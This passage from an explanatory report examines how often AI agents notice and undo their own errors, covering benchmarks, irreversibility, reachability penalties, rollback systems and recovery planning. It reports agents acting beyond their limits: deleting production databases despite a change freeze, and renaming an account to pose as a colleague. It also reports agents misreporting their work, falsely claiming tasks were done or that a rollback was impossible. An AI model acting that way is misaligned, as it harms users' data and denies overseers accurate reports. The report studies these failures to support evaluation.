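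Newer agents may well recover more often, since all four models are well behind the best of late 2026 and the web runs date from August 2025. On tasks where all three desktop models made errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 64.4% of its errors, while the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 43.8%.

The gap between desktop and web tasks is hard to interpret because the web runs used a different model and different agent software. The web records also contain no screenshots, so the annotators may have missed recoveries that screenshots would have shown.

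When agents recovered, they usually did so quickly. The median was two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, although the slowest recoveries took 78 and 48 steps, respectively. In one web run, the agent was supposed to enter a departure airport on an airline's site but typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead. It noticed at the next step and was back on the airline's site three steps later. The mistake was visible on the screen and changed nothing in the airline's records.

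Agents completed tasks about as often when they recovered from only some of their errors as when they recovered from none. Among the 727 runs with at least one error, agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they recovered from every error, 18.0% when they recovered from some and 20.6% when they recovered from none. Partial recovery may look no better than none because a run with partial recovery must contain at least two errors, while a run with no recovery may contain only one. The higher completion rate with full recovery doesn't prove that recovery leads to success, because an easy task makes both more likely.

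Duan and colleagues also found that after a successful recovery, agents recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type, compared with 47.5% of later errors of a different type. They suggest that agents reuse a correction that has worked once. Some types of error may also be easy to correct, in which case the first recovery shows only that the error was easy. An evaluator shouldn't give an agent more credit just because it corrected something earlier in the run.

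If a supervisor could predict which errors an agent would correct, people could concentrate on the rest. Duan and colleagues trained a program to predict this from the five steps up to and including the error. It identified 59% to 75% of the errors the agent would leave uncorrected, depending on the agent's model. But somebody first has to tell the program that an error has occurred, so it can't help with the silent errors a supervisor most needs to find.

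### Silent errors and four levels of help

Dokme and colleagues focused on errors that change stored data. Ten open-weight models attempted 487 tasks, and a program searched the resulting 4,568 runs for changes that differed from the tasks' reference solutions. The researchers selected 129 errors from 1,886 candidates and saved a checkpoint after each error with the state of the simulated system and the agent's history. Of these errors, 38 come from customer service at a phone company or bank, 37 from scripted series of requests and 54 from personal apps.

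Twelve models then continued from the checkpoints, for a total of 5,760 runs. Each model faced each error four times:

- with no help
- with a notice that an earlier action was a mistake
- with the location of the mistaken action
- with a repair plan, which describes the error and gives a tested way to undo it if one exists

GPT-6.1-sol and GPT-5.4-mini did not attempt the personal apps. The table separates runs in which the agent corrected the error from complete recoveries, in which it also finished the task, left protected data intact and, where there was a customer, reported the error honestly.

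| Model and result | No help | Notice | Location | Repair plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-sol, corrected | 21% | 21% | 27% | 43% |
| GPT-6.1-sol, complete recovery | 16% | 15% | 16% | 27% |
| Gemma-4-31B, corrected | 3% | 4% | 3% | 16% |
| Gemma-4-31B, complete recovery | 3% | 4% | 3% | 12% |
| All 12 models, corrected | 2% | 2% | 2% | 11% |
| All 12 models, complete recovery | 2% | 2% | 2% | 5% |

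GPT-6.1-sol was by far the best of the twelve models, even though it ran with low reasoning effort. Without a plan, the average model corrected one error in fifty.

For most models, a notice of the error or its location made almost no difference. Eleven of the twelve corrected no customer-service errors until they received a plan, even though the location identified the exact action in a history they could read. The exception, GPT-6.1-sol, corrected 24% of customer-service errors with no help, 29% with a notice, 37% with the location and 42% with a plan.

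This complicates the advice to improve detection first. The phone company's imaginary agent corrects 80% of the errors it notices, so noticing more of them would help a lot. But most of the models Dokme and colleagues tested would gain little from better detection alone, because they seldom correct an error even after someone points it out.

An agent can also correct an error without finishing the job. With a plan, Llama-3.3-70B corrected 10 of the 38 customer-service errors, but in all ten of those runs it failed to give the customer what they had asked for. The residual error rate doesn't depend on whether the agent finishes the job, so the correction rate is closer to d × c than the rate of complete recovery is.

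Task success is a much less useful measure, since 40 of the 84 successful runs in the personal apps left the error in place. In a smaller study with three runs per checkpoint, GPT-5.5 passed the task's own test in 36 of 54 customer-service runs without help, but it didn't correct the error in any of the 54.

Admitting an error isn't evidence that the agent corrected it. On customer-service errors that had a known fix, gpt-oss-20b with a plan told the customer about the error in 61% of runs but corrected none of the errors.

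With a plan, agents later undid about one in nine of their corrections: 13 of 84 in the scripted requests, 4 of 58 in customer service and 1 of 26 in the personal apps. In a separate test, the researchers' software made the correction and recorded it in the agent's history, but agents still undid it in 20 of 180 runs. An evaluator should therefore check the account when the run ends, even if a correction appeared earlier.

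### When repair became impossible

An agent can't be blamed for leaving an error that nobody could fix. Before testing any model, Dokme and colleagues looked for a sequence of permitted actions that would undo each of the 129 errors. They found one for 57 errors, proved from the software's code that none existed for 15, and could not tell whether one existed for the other 57. No model corrected any of the 15 errors that were proven unfixable. Of the 57 with a known fix, 12 were not corrected by any model at any level of help.

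For 30 of the scripted-request runs, they also worked out when repair became impossible. After each action, they checked whether the agent could still restore the correct data from the system's current state.

| When repair became impossible | Runs |
|---|---|
| At the mistaken action itself | 9 |
| Not before the end of the run | 14 |
| Unknown | 7 |

In one of the nine, a user asked the agent to add a company's stock to a watchlist. The agent had no function for this at the time, so it placed an order to buy one share and told the user that it had added the stock to the list. The trading system can cancel an order but can't delete it, so no later action could restore the original order book. Requiring that restoration is a strict standard, since many customers would accept a cancellation.

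In the 23 cases with a known answer, the opportunity to undo the error never ended partway through the run. Faster detection would have made no difference in nine of them, and slow detection would have been good enough in the other fourteen. But these simulated applications change only when somebody calls a function. At a real phone company, the customer may land abroad before the agent notices its mistake, so the time window still matters for errors that the agent could otherwise undo.

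Correction rates also varied by the kind of error. On scripted requests with a known fix, models with a plan corrected 57 of 156 unwanted changes to other data, 11 of 48 changes to the wrong item and 2 of 24 wrong values. In the personal apps, they restored deleted records in only 2 of 60 runs, so an average rate would greatly overstate how often they recover from deletions.

### Why one study reports 55% and another 16%

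More than half of the gap between these rates comes from differences in what each study counts. The 16% is GPT-6.1-sol's rate of complete recovery, which also requires finishing the task and telling the customer. Without those two requirements, the rate is 21%, which still includes errors that nobody can fix. The study with three runs per checkpoint used only the 37 customer-service and scripted-request errors with a known fix. GPT-6.1-sol corrected the error without help in 41 of those 111 runs (37%).

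Duan and colleagues also define recovery more broadly, counting cases where the agent finds a valid way around the error but never fixes it. If the same error returns later, they record a new error and still count the first recovery, whereas Dokme and colleagues check whether the correction lasts to the end.

The studies also counted different kinds of errors. Duan and colleagues included clicking the wrong field or switching back and forth between two pages, which the next screen often makes obvious. Dokme and colleagues included an error only if it changed stored data and left something to repair, and such errors are usually silent.

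Duan and colleagues observed how agents handled their own errors, while most agents in the other study inherited an error from a different model. GPT-6.1-sol always inherited another model's error, because only the ten open-weight models produced checkpoints. It's unclear whether this raises or lowers the correction rate. A strong model may easily spot a weaker model's mistakes and would probably find its own harder to spot. But the inherited history appears as the agent's own work, which models tend to judge leniently.

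The choice of model can matter more than any of this. On the same 111 runs without help, GPT-6.1-sol corrected 41 errors, GPT-5.5 corrected 6, and GPT-5.4-mini corrected none.

The customer-service errors with a known fix are the best match for the phone company's agent. All 18 come from telecom tasks, and in 17 of them the agent acted on the wrong item, such as by enabling roaming on the wrong line. Without help, GPT-6.1-sol corrected these errors in 27 of 54 runs. The other seven models in that comparison corrected none in a combined 378 runs. The phone company's illustrative value of 0.48 for d × c is therefore about right for the best of these models and far too high for the rest. If the company switched to a cheaper model and kept the old recovery credit, it would expect 52 uncorrected errors a month, but all 100 errors might go uncorrected.

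### Errors that survived to the end of a run

Two other benchmarks start from natural errors in desktop tasks. In both, researchers took failed runs, found the action that caused each failure, and had an agent take over at that action or some steps later without warning it about the error. They then recorded whether the agent showed awareness of the error and whether it finished the task.

Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, built 1,216 test cases in which the agent takes over up to five steps after the error. Qwen3-VL-Plus finished 55.1% of tasks when it took over immediately and 33.5% when it took over after five steps, while GPT 5.1's success rate fell from 23.4% to 11.2%. The researchers suggest that each step moves the computer further from the goal, and that the history of steps after the error misleads the agent.

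Qwen3-VL-Plus showed awareness of 65.4% of the errors, the highest rate among the proprietary models. The researchers disclose that they work for Alibaba Cloud, which developed it. GPT 5.1 showed awareness of about a third, whether it worked alone or with Jedi-7B, a model that finds where to click on the screen. Yet when it took over immediately, it finished 23.4% of tasks alone and 55.8% with Jedi-7B. Since awareness hardly changed, the gain must have come mostly from acting more accurately. Some of the gain may be unrelated to the error, because accurate clicking also helps with the rest of the task.

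*CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses longer tasks that often involve several applications. Six agents each resumed their own failed runs, up to 25 steps after the error. No agent's rate of awareness of the error exceeded 44.0% at any delay. GPT 5.5 had the highest completion rate, finishing 25.5% of tasks in at least one of three attempts.

These errors took a median of 17 steps to become evident, and 60% became evident only at the final step. For example, a user asked Kimi-K3 to place their usual order at a restaurant. The agent failed to open the order history at step 3 but continued anyway, and the error became evident only at step 43, when the agent falsely reported that it had finished. The recoveries that Duan and colleagues observed took a median of two or three steps. Together, these results suggest that agents correct visible errors quickly but leave many others uncorrected.

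Agents passed the task's automatic check only slightly more often when they had recognised their error (15.6% of runs, averaged across the six agents) than when they hadn't (12.2%). This check seems to be more lenient than the one behind the 25.5%, because GPT 5.5 passed it in over 30% of single attempts. When Claude Opus 4.8 took control five steps after its errors, it noticed 44.0% of them but finished none of those tasks. Hu and colleagues report that agents often identified a problem but left the wrong data unchanged or repaired only some of the consequences.

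An agent's success rate on the original tasks was a poor predictor of how often it noticed its own errors. Kimi-K3 completed 66.9% of the tasks the researchers used to build the benchmark when it started them from scratch, but it noticed at most 18.5% of the errors in its own failed runs. OpenCUA-72B completed only 5.1% of the tasks but noticed up to 26.1% of its errors. A company can't assume that a more capable agent will also be better at finding its own mistakes.

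Training can raise an agent's awareness of errors. Hu and colleagues trained a small model on examples of agents recovering from natural errors, and its awareness rose from 19.9% to 35.2%. Training on successful runs of the same tasks raised it only to 23.6%. After the recovery training, the model still finished only 1.9% of the tasks its earlier version had failed.

An evaluator can't use these rates as d × c for all of an agent's errors, because both benchmarks take their errors from failed runs. Hu and colleagues also define the cause of a failure as an action that the agent did not undo, which excludes every error it had already corrected. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors and corrects 55 as it works. If it then resumes from the remaining 45 in a test and corrects 9, its measured recovery rate will be 20%. Applying that rate to all 100 errors would give 80 uncorrected errors, but the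 agent left 45 at the end of its ordinary work. Counting the 9 corrections from the test would also be wrong, unless the company plans to send agents back over finished work.

### What injected errors can measure

Researchers can inject errors to give every agent the same problem, repeat the test easily, and study one part of recovery at a time. But these tests measure something narrower than a reader would assume from their headline figures.

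Bang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Recovery*, tested whether agents can return a computer to an earlier state. They stopped successful runs of desktop tasks partway and had a model take wrong actions from there. An agent then had up to ten steps to restore the state before those actions. They checked the result by comparing the screen with the original and replaying the rest of the successful run. Replaying could reveal problems the screen didn't show, such as a hidden settings file the agent had left altered.

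Agents rarely went back to correct errors without being told to. The strongest open-source agent, EvoCUA-32B, did so less than 1% of the time on average. Telling agents to recover and showing them the state to aim for raised the success rate by an average of 17.86 percentage points across the agents tested.

The figure of less than 1% counts only returns to the earlier state. An agent that fixed the error by carrying on from the wrong state would fail this test, so agents may correct more than 1% of their errors. The results with explicit instructions give some evidence about c, the chance of correcting an error after noticing it, but these agents received a picture of the correct state, which an agent in service would have to work out for itself.

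A poor attempt at recovery might also do harm. When Bang and colleagues added a recovery step to complete tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate rose from 70.3% to 71.8%, while EvoCUA-32B's fell from 54.9% to 51.6%. They ran each version only twice, so both changes could be due to chance. But they also found agents acting as if a failed restoration had worked. One agent that was supposed to change a font tried to scroll through a font menu that was no longer open.

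In *UndoBench*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) injected a different kind of fault. An agent asks a payment system to charge a customer 1,200 for a subscription. The system makes the charge, but its reply gets lost. The agent sees only a time-out, and a retry may charge the customer twice.

Researchers ran each task with and without the fault, a missing reply, to distinguish agents that failed to recover from those that couldn't do the task at all. In the main experiment, two small Llama models completed 83.54% of tasks without the fault. When the reply went missing, they got 46.72% of those tasks right. When the agent simply retried, 53.33% of runs produced a duplicate charge, message or other effect. Two newer models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, did no better. With simple retries, Gemini got 21.08% of the tasks it could complete right, and GLM got 21.89%.

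The timing of the fault and the software around the agent had a much larger effect than the choice of model. The table gives pooled results for Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, again counting only tasks the models could complete without the fault.

| When the fault occurred | Safeguard | Tasks | Still got it right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | Simple retry | 12 | 78.44% |
| During the change | Simple retry | 4 | 0% |
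| During the change | Check the system before retrying | 4 | 25.89% |
| After the change, reply lost | Simple retry | 12 | 21.48% |
| After the change, reply lost | Check the system before retrying | 4 | 75.00% |
| After the change, reply lost | Server ignores repeated requests | 12 | 97.24% |

When the server recognised repeated requests and ignored them, the same two models succeeded nearly every time, up from about one time in five. But the averages are imprecise because there were few tasks. The 95% confidence interval for Gemini 3.8 Flash's 21.08% average runs from about 3% to 44%.

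For the phone company, these results count toward p more than toward recovery, because the account is still correct until the agent repeats the request. A server that ignores repeated requests prevents the error, so it lowers p and doesn't count as recovery.

The errors agents make on their own are often harder to notice than a time-out. Hu and colleagues traced 57.3% of the failures in their benchmark to mistakes in planning or perception, such as choosing records from the wrong year, and only 19.1% to poor execution. In a training set built from injected errors, they estimate that poor execution accounts for 71.2% of the errors. Bu and colleagues found that agents had much more trouble recovering from errors in planning and in judging progress than from execution errors. A test made up mostly of injected execution errors will therefore tend to overstate how often an agent recovers once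 deployed.

### Matching the measurements to the formula

None of the six studies measures every term in p(1 − dc), but each offers evidence for at least one.

| Term | Closest measurement | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| p, the raw error rate | Errors per run, from Duan and colleagues | Depends on the task, and includes slips that change no data |
| d, the chance of noticing in time | Awareness rates, from Hu and colleagues and Bu and colleagues | Covers only errors from failed runs, soon after takeover |
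| c, the chance of correcting a noticed error | Corrections after a notice or the location, from Dokme and colleagues | The agent may not have noticed these errors by itself |
| dc, the share of errors recovered | Corrections without help, from Dokme and colleagues | Most agents inherited the error from another model |

The phone company can take p from its own record of wrong changes, but c is harder to measure because a tester would have to follow every error that an agent notices by itself and count how many it fully corrects. The aware runs that Hu and colleagues recorded come closest, but for those runs they report only whether the whole task passed.

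GPT-6.1-sol's results show how uncertain c is. On the 37 errors with a known fix, it made 41 corrections in 111 runs without help, so dc, the probability that it both notices and corrects an error, is about 0.37. If being given a notice is equivalent to noticing the error, then c is the correction rate in runs with a notice, and d can be estimated as dc divided by c. But being given the error's location or a repair plan could also be treated as equivalent to noticing it, and c would then be the correction rate in runs with that help.

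| Help treated as equivalent to noticing | Corrected | Implied c | Implied d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 45 of 111 | 0.41 | 0.91 |
| Location | 49 of 111 | 0.44 | 0.84 |
| Repair plan | 91 of 111 | 0.82 | 0.45 |

If receiving a notice is equivalent to noticing an error unaided, GPT-6.1-sol notices nearly all of these errors but is poor at correcting them. If receiving a plan is the better equivalent, it misses more than half of the errors but corrects most of those it notices. The true rates are probably somewhere in between, because a notice doesn't identify the error and a plan also explains how to fix it. A developer would have reason to work on correction under the first assumption and on detection under the second.

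An evaluator who only needs the residual error rate can avoid this problem by measuring dc directly. The phone company could apply Dokme and colleagues' method to its own agent's errors. It would save the account's state after each wrong change, let the agent continue without help, and check the account at the end of the run.

The company would still have to add the time limit, because none of these studies gave the agent a deadline set by real-world events, such as a customer's flight landing. A correction made too late to help the customer could still count as a success.

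## Actions that cannot be undone

An agent can notice an error at once and know exactly how the account should look, but be unable to correct it. HRA gives no credit for recovery in that case, which is why Xing and colleagues rule out recovery for irreversible tasks. Because c is zero for these actions, the phone company can lower their residual error rate only by preventing errors.

The time window is the number of minutes during which a correction would still work. If an agent makes a wrong roaming change an hour before the customer lands, the window is 60 minutes. If a phone number goes straight to a new owner, the window is zero, and no agent can correct the mistake in time. Many actions fall between these two cases, so estimating the window is more useful than asking whether an action is reversible.

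### HEART's multiplier for actions with no obvious way back

The Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), which Jerry Williams introduced in 1985, counts having no obvious way to reverse an unintended action among the conditions that make errors more likely. The analyst starts with the nominal error probability for a generic type of task and adjusts it for the conditions present. *Human reliability analysis in de-energization of power line using HEART* (Aghaei, Mirzaei Aliabadi and colleagues, 2021) reproduces the full list of 38 conditions. Having no obvious way to reverse an unintended action can multiply the error probability by up to 8, and a shortage of time for detecting and correcting errors by up to 11. Only unfamiliarity with the situation has a larger multiplier, 17.

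The calculation is

error probability = nominal probability × [(m₁ − 1)a₁ + 1] × [(m₂ − 1)a₂ + 1] × …

where m is a condition's maximum multiplier and a is the share of its full effect, from 0 to 1, that the analyst thinks applies. Changing the state of a system by following procedures, with some checking, has a nominal probability of 0.003. If the reversal condition applies at half strength, the bracket is 7 × 0.5 + 1 = 4.5 and the error probability rises to 0.0135. At full strength it would be 0.024.

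The evidence for the multiplier of 8 is hard to judge. Bell and Williams (2016), in *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, reviewed some 25,000 papers and other sources, found 180 papers with usable error data, and left 32 of the 38 multipliers unchanged, including this one. But they kept a multiplier if new evidence supported it or if they found nothing to challenge it, so this one may be unchanged only because nobody had tested it.

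HEART raises the error probability, while IDHEAS-ECA withholds recovery credit, but both adjustments may partly account for the same lost chance to correct errors. HEART's nominal probabilities seem to include some correction already, since the description of one task type mentions people having time to correct potential errors. If people normally corrected seven errors in eight, removing every means of correction would leave eight times as many uncorrected. An evaluator who has counted all of an agent's errors, including those it later fixed, should therefore set c to zero for irreversible actions and not also multiply the error probability by 8.

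Because HEART's condition includes the word "obvious", it also covers cases where a way back exists but the person can't see it. Similarly, an agent might have an undo function that its instructions never mention. The action is then technically reversible, but the agent may leave as many errors uncorrected as if it were irreversible.

### Four classes of effect

Sorting actions into reversible and irreversible leaves out refunds, apologies and changed passwords. Most of what a company can do after an error falls into four classes.

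| Class | What a later action can do | Example | Recovery credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully restorable | Bring back the earlier state before harm occurs | Turning roaming off again before anyone travels | Yes, if the cues, monitoring and time are also there |
| Compensable | Offset the effect without restoring the earlier state | Refunding a wrong charge | Only where the offset leaves nobody worse off |
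| Only mitigable | Reduce the harm but leave some of it | Warning a customer after sending their address to a stranger | None, but the loss is smaller |
| Irreversible | Nothing useful | Deleting the only copy of a voicemail | None |

Mitigation reduces the cost of a failure without changing how often failures occur. Suppose the agent leaks two customers' details a month, each leak costs $1,000 on average, and a quick warning cuts that to $200. The expected loss falls from $2,000 a month to $400. An evaluator who recorded this as an 80% recovery rate would get the same expected loss but would report 0.4 leaks a month, even though two customers' details are still leaked every month.

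Many actions don't stay in one class. For example, many email programs can hold a sent message for a few seconds, during which the sender can restore the earlier state completely. Once the message arrives, deleting the sender's copy doesn't remove the recipient's. If the email gave the wrong time for an engineer's visit, a second email can correct the mistake, provided the customer reads it before taking the morning off. If the email contained somebody else's medical details, a second email can only ask the recipient to delete the first.

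Whether a leak can be undone depends mainly on whether the owner can replace the secret. A company can change a leaked password, and no harm remains if nobody used the old one in the meantime, but it can't change a customer's date of birth. It may also struggle to establish that nobody used or copied the secret, so an evaluator should hesitate to class a leak as fully restorable just because nobody has complained.

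After a deletion, a backup can restore data only as it was when the last copy was made. If a company copies its database at 2 a.m. and the agent deletes it at 6 p.m., the restored database will lack 16 hours of changes. The company may or may not be able to reconstruct those changes from other records, such as payment receipts.

A refund returns the money but doesn't undo what happened while the customer was without it. A customer whose account was nearly empty may have paid an overdraft fee or missed the rent. The company can reimburse the fee, but it can fully compensate only the customers whose losses it knows about.

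Some systems keep deleted records for 30 days and then erase them, so whether a deletion can be undone depends on how soon somebody notices it. Suppose an agent's wrong deletions occur evenly over time, an audit every 90 days finds all of them, and restoring a record takes two days. The company can then restore only the records deleted in the 28 days before each audit, which is 28/90, or 31%, of those wrongly deleted. With an audit every 30 days, it could restore 28/30, or 93%, which is three times the share with no change to the agent.

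Permissions matter as much as delay. An agent may be able to delete a record but need an administrator to restore it. Any credit for the recovery then belongs to the administrator, and the time available for repair has to cover the wait for one. Simulated tests tend to miss the effect of delay, since in the runs that Dokme and colleagues traced, an error either was impossible to repair as soon as the agent made it or stayed repairable throughout.

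A fixed list of irreversible functions is a poor guide. For each action, an evaluator should record who can reverse it, what permissions they need and how long they have. The evaluator should recheck the entry if the company changes its retention period or the agent's access.

### Measuring what an action puts out of reach

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, treat irreversibility mathematically by measuring how many situations an action makes unreachable. They wanted to train agents to avoid needless damage, such as breaking a vase while crossing a room, without having to list every kind of damage in advance.

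A state is a complete description of the environment at one moment. The reachability of state y from state x is

R(x; y) = the highest average value of γᴺ that any policy can achieve

where a policy is a rule for choosing actions, N is the number of steps it takes to get from x to y, and γ is a number up to 1 that makes distant states count for less. If y is out of reach, R is 0. If γ is 1, R is simply the best possible chance of ever getting there.

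The simplest penalty asks how hard it is to return to a baseline, such as the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. This penalty reaches its maximum after any irreversible action, so an agent that has broken one vase has no reason to spare the next hundred. Krakovna and colleagues instead compare what is reachable from the current state x with what is reachable from the baseline b, and average the losses over all n states:

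relative reachability penalty = (1/n) × sum over all states s of max(R(b; s) − R(x; s), 0)

A phone account with two settings shows how this works. Roaming is on or off, and the customer either holds the number or has lost it to somebody else. The agent can switch roaming at any time, but it can't get the number back. With γ = 0.9, the reachability of each state is:

| State | From the baseline (number held, roaming off) | After turning roaming on | After releasing the number |
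|---|---|---|---|
| Held, off | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Held, on | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Released, off | 0.9 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Released, on | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Turning roaming on lowers the reachability of two states by 0.1 and 0.09, for a penalty of 0.19/4 = 0.0475. Releasing the number lowers the reachability of two states by 1 and 0.9, for a penalty of 1.9/4 = 0.475, which is ten times as large. With γ = 1, the penalties would be 0 and 0.5, because only permanent losses would count.

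The agent's total reward is its task reward minus a weighted penalty. An agent can still break eggs to make an omelette, because the task is worth more than the penalty, whereas a flat ban on irreversible actions would prevent it from making one.

The baseline is hard to choose. If the agent compares the world with how it was at the start, it has a reason to stop other people's irreversible actions, for example by taking sushi away from someone about to eat it. If it compares the world with one where it never acted, it may rescue a vase from the end of a conveyor belt, collect the reward, and put the vase back on the belt to break. Krakovna and colleagues instead compare each action with doing nothing for that one step. They run both versions forward to catch delayed effects, such as a vase that breaks two steps after the agent puts it on the belt.

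They tested these choices in small grid worlds. In one, the shortest route to the goal pushed a box into a corner, from which the agent could never move it. Agents with the simple penalty took that route under every baseline, while agents with the relative reachability penalty took a longer one. Relative reachability combined with the step-by-step baseline worked in all three main tests.

Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that the measure has several limitations. It requires calculating how reachable each state is from every other state, which is feasible only in tiny environments. An account with 20 on/off settings has about a million states and a trillion pairs. The measure also accounts for the time it takes to reach a state, but not for anything else used or lost along the way. And doing nothing can be a bad baseline. If an agent driving on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes,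 so the agent would get no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash is the standard of comparison.

The penalty also weights all states equally, although a customer cares far more about keeping a phone number than about most other settings. Equal weighting makes the penalty level off as losses accumulate. If a company holds many numbers and the agent releases one for good, half of all possible combinations become unreachable, and the penalty is 0.5 with γ = 1. Releasing two gives 0.75 and releasing ten gives 0.999, so releasing ninety more adds almost nothing to the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning weights from human feedback, which might help.

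The biggest limitation of reachability for recovery credit is that it assumes the best possible policy rather than the agent's own. It can show that a way back exists, but not that this agent will notice its error and recover. The result also depends on what the state description includes. If it covers the company's mailbox but not what the recipient has read, deleting a message will look like a full restoration.

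### What a rollback can and cannot restore

A rollback system returns an agent and its environment to an earlier saved point. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes one that saves a checkpoint of the environment's state and the agent's history before each action. A language model reviews the run whenever the agent requests a rollback, and at intervals that get shorter if the last review found signs of trouble. If the reviewer decides to roll back, the system finds the stretch of the run that probably contains the error. It then restores the latest checkpoint that is free of the conditions behind the failure, so that the agent keeps as much good work as possible.

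The agent also keeps notes on what it learned and why the attempt failed. The notes leave out claims about the current state, such as "roaming is now on", because the rollback may have made them false. Across three benchmarks, the system raised average success rates by up to 6.57 percentage points.

Restoring the history and the environment together avoids the mismatch that Pakhomov and colleagues found harmful, where a clean history hides an error that remains in the environment. But this only works if the software can save and restore the whole environment, which is possible for a simulated phone company but not for a real mobile network or a customer's inbox.

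*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an effect that a local rollback would miss. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. Instead of looking Turner up, it renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent its question to a different colleague and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent's own state to an earlier point would leave the renamed account in the company's directory.

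A restored agent may also repeat what it has already done. If the rollback removes a payment from the agent's history but the bank has already made it, the agent may pay again. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which current rollback frameworks allowed this. The usual protection is to attach a key to each request so that the server can recognise a repeat. Sah and colleagues found that ignoring repeated requests prevented nearly all such errors in their tests. But Wang and colleagues point out that an agent's model writes the request afresh each time, so a key derived from the first version may not match the second.

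A company can reduce this risk by listing payments, messages and other outside effects in a record separate from the checkpoints, and showing that record to the agent after every restore. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that outside commitments should stay traceable to the internal records that authorised them. They surveyed 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks and found much more research on storing and retrieving it than on recovering when it goes wrong.

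When an action can't be rolled back, the company has to compensate for it, and compensation can also fail. Suppose the agent makes 100 wrong charges and tries to refund them all. If seven refunds fail because the customers have closed their cards, c is at best 0.93. If another three refunds time out and the agent sends them twice, it has also made three new errors, which count toward p.

HEART's figures suggest that procedures and checking greatly reduce human error. Someone who has to restore a system or change its state in a single attempt, without supervision or procedures, has a nominal error probability of 0.26. With procedures and some checking, it is 0.003. Agents may differ, but a refund process that the company has written down and tested deserves more credit than one the agent has to improvise.

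Wang and colleagues also estimated how often a local restore would be enough, by having a language model, Claude, annotate 95 failed runs from several systems of cooperating agents. Restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again after the restore. Notes like those in Yu and colleagues' system might help with some of these, if the reviewer had diagnosed the fault correctly. In 31% of the runs, something flagged a deviation, but no response corrected it.

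These figures can't give an overall recovery rate, because the sample contains only failures. Most of the runs also involved answering research questions, which seldom changes anything outside the agent. An agent that handles payments would probably have more effects that a local restore can't undo.

### Choosing a response when full restoration is impossible

If an agent can't restore the earlier state, it has to choose among imperfect responses. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) studied which responses people prefer. They define harm recovery as getting from a harmful state to a safe one, where "safe" means the agent has repaired or reduced the harm as far as possible. Their definition is broader than the one in this report because it includes mitigation.

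In one example, an agent posts a spreadsheet of sensitive employee information in a company's general chat channel instead of the private accounting channel. It then deletes the message, checks that only the accounting team still has access, posts the file in the right place and tells the people concerned. These steps restore everything that matters if nobody opened the file in the meantime, but they can't undo the disclosure to anyone who did.

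Li and colleagues asked 20 people with programming skills to compare recovery plans and explain their choices. From the answers they drew up eight criteria, including speed, thoroughness, avoiding new harm and respect for the user's choices. A larger group then made 1,130 pairwise comparisons of plans. They tended to prefer quick, narrowly targeted plans, even when these were somewhat less thorough and did less for long-term prevention. Preferences also depended on context, and communication and user choice counted for more in scenarios about mental health support.

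The raters often disagreed. On the 130 pairs that two people rated, their agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.15, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If each rater picked each plan half the time, they would have agreed on about 57% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Li and colleagues think the disagreement reflects real differences in values, not just noise. Either way, a company should decide what counts as an acceptable response to each kind of harm before it tests an agent, or the score may depend on who assigns it.

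They also built BackBench, a set of 50 recovery tasks on a simulated computer, covering harms such as lost data, exposed information and malicious programs. Each task gives the agent either 15 or 50 steps. In the basic version, Claude Sonnet 4.5 simply tried to fix the problem. In another, the system generated ten plans, and a small model trained on the human comparisons picked one to carry out. People preferred this version's work to the basic version's about 67% of the time. When a general model chose the plan using the written criteria instead, the figure was about 61%.

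So choosing among several plans helps, but these percentages don't provide a value for c. An agent can win a comparison while leaving most of the harm in place, if the other agent leaves more. The study also doesn't measure d, because the researchers told the agents that harm had occurred. Li and colleagues warn that having recovery tools could weaken the incentive to prevent harm. That would be especially bad for irreversible actions, where prevention is the only protection.

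### Two deletions of live data

Replit is an online service whose AI agent builds and runs software for users. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was using it to build an application when the agent deleted the live production database, despite a freeze on all changes to the project. When Lemkin questioned the agent, it responded that it had run commands without authorisation, according to Fortune (2025).

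The agent also told Lemkin, falsely, that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and, in a post that LatestLY reproduces, reported that "the rollback did work". The AI Incident Database dates that post to 19 July, about a day after Lemkin first reported the deletion. Replit's quick-start guide, which The Stack quotes, had already stated that a rollback reverses database changes.

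The agent's false statement spread beyond the conversation. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* reported that Lemkin could not roll back the changes, although it also reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company had backups.

The data could therefore be restored, at least to the last checkpoint. But the agent earns no recovery credit, because Lemkin restored it. The agent's answer made recovery less likely, since a user who believed it would have given up on data that was still there. In HEART's terms, it hid an available means of reversal. Evaluators should therefore use the system's documentation and a trial restore to establish what is reversible, rather than rely on the agent's answer. The agent's claim that it panicked deserves similar caution, because the agent was also wrong about something anyone could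 check.

In the second case, from 2026, an AI agent deleted a company's production database and all the backups of its storage volume. The company's founder, lifeof_jer, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6 in the programming tool Cursor, deleted everything with a single request to Railway, the company's hosting provider. It took nine seconds. When asked to explain, the agent listed the safety rules it had broken, which shows how little recognising an error can help after an action like this.

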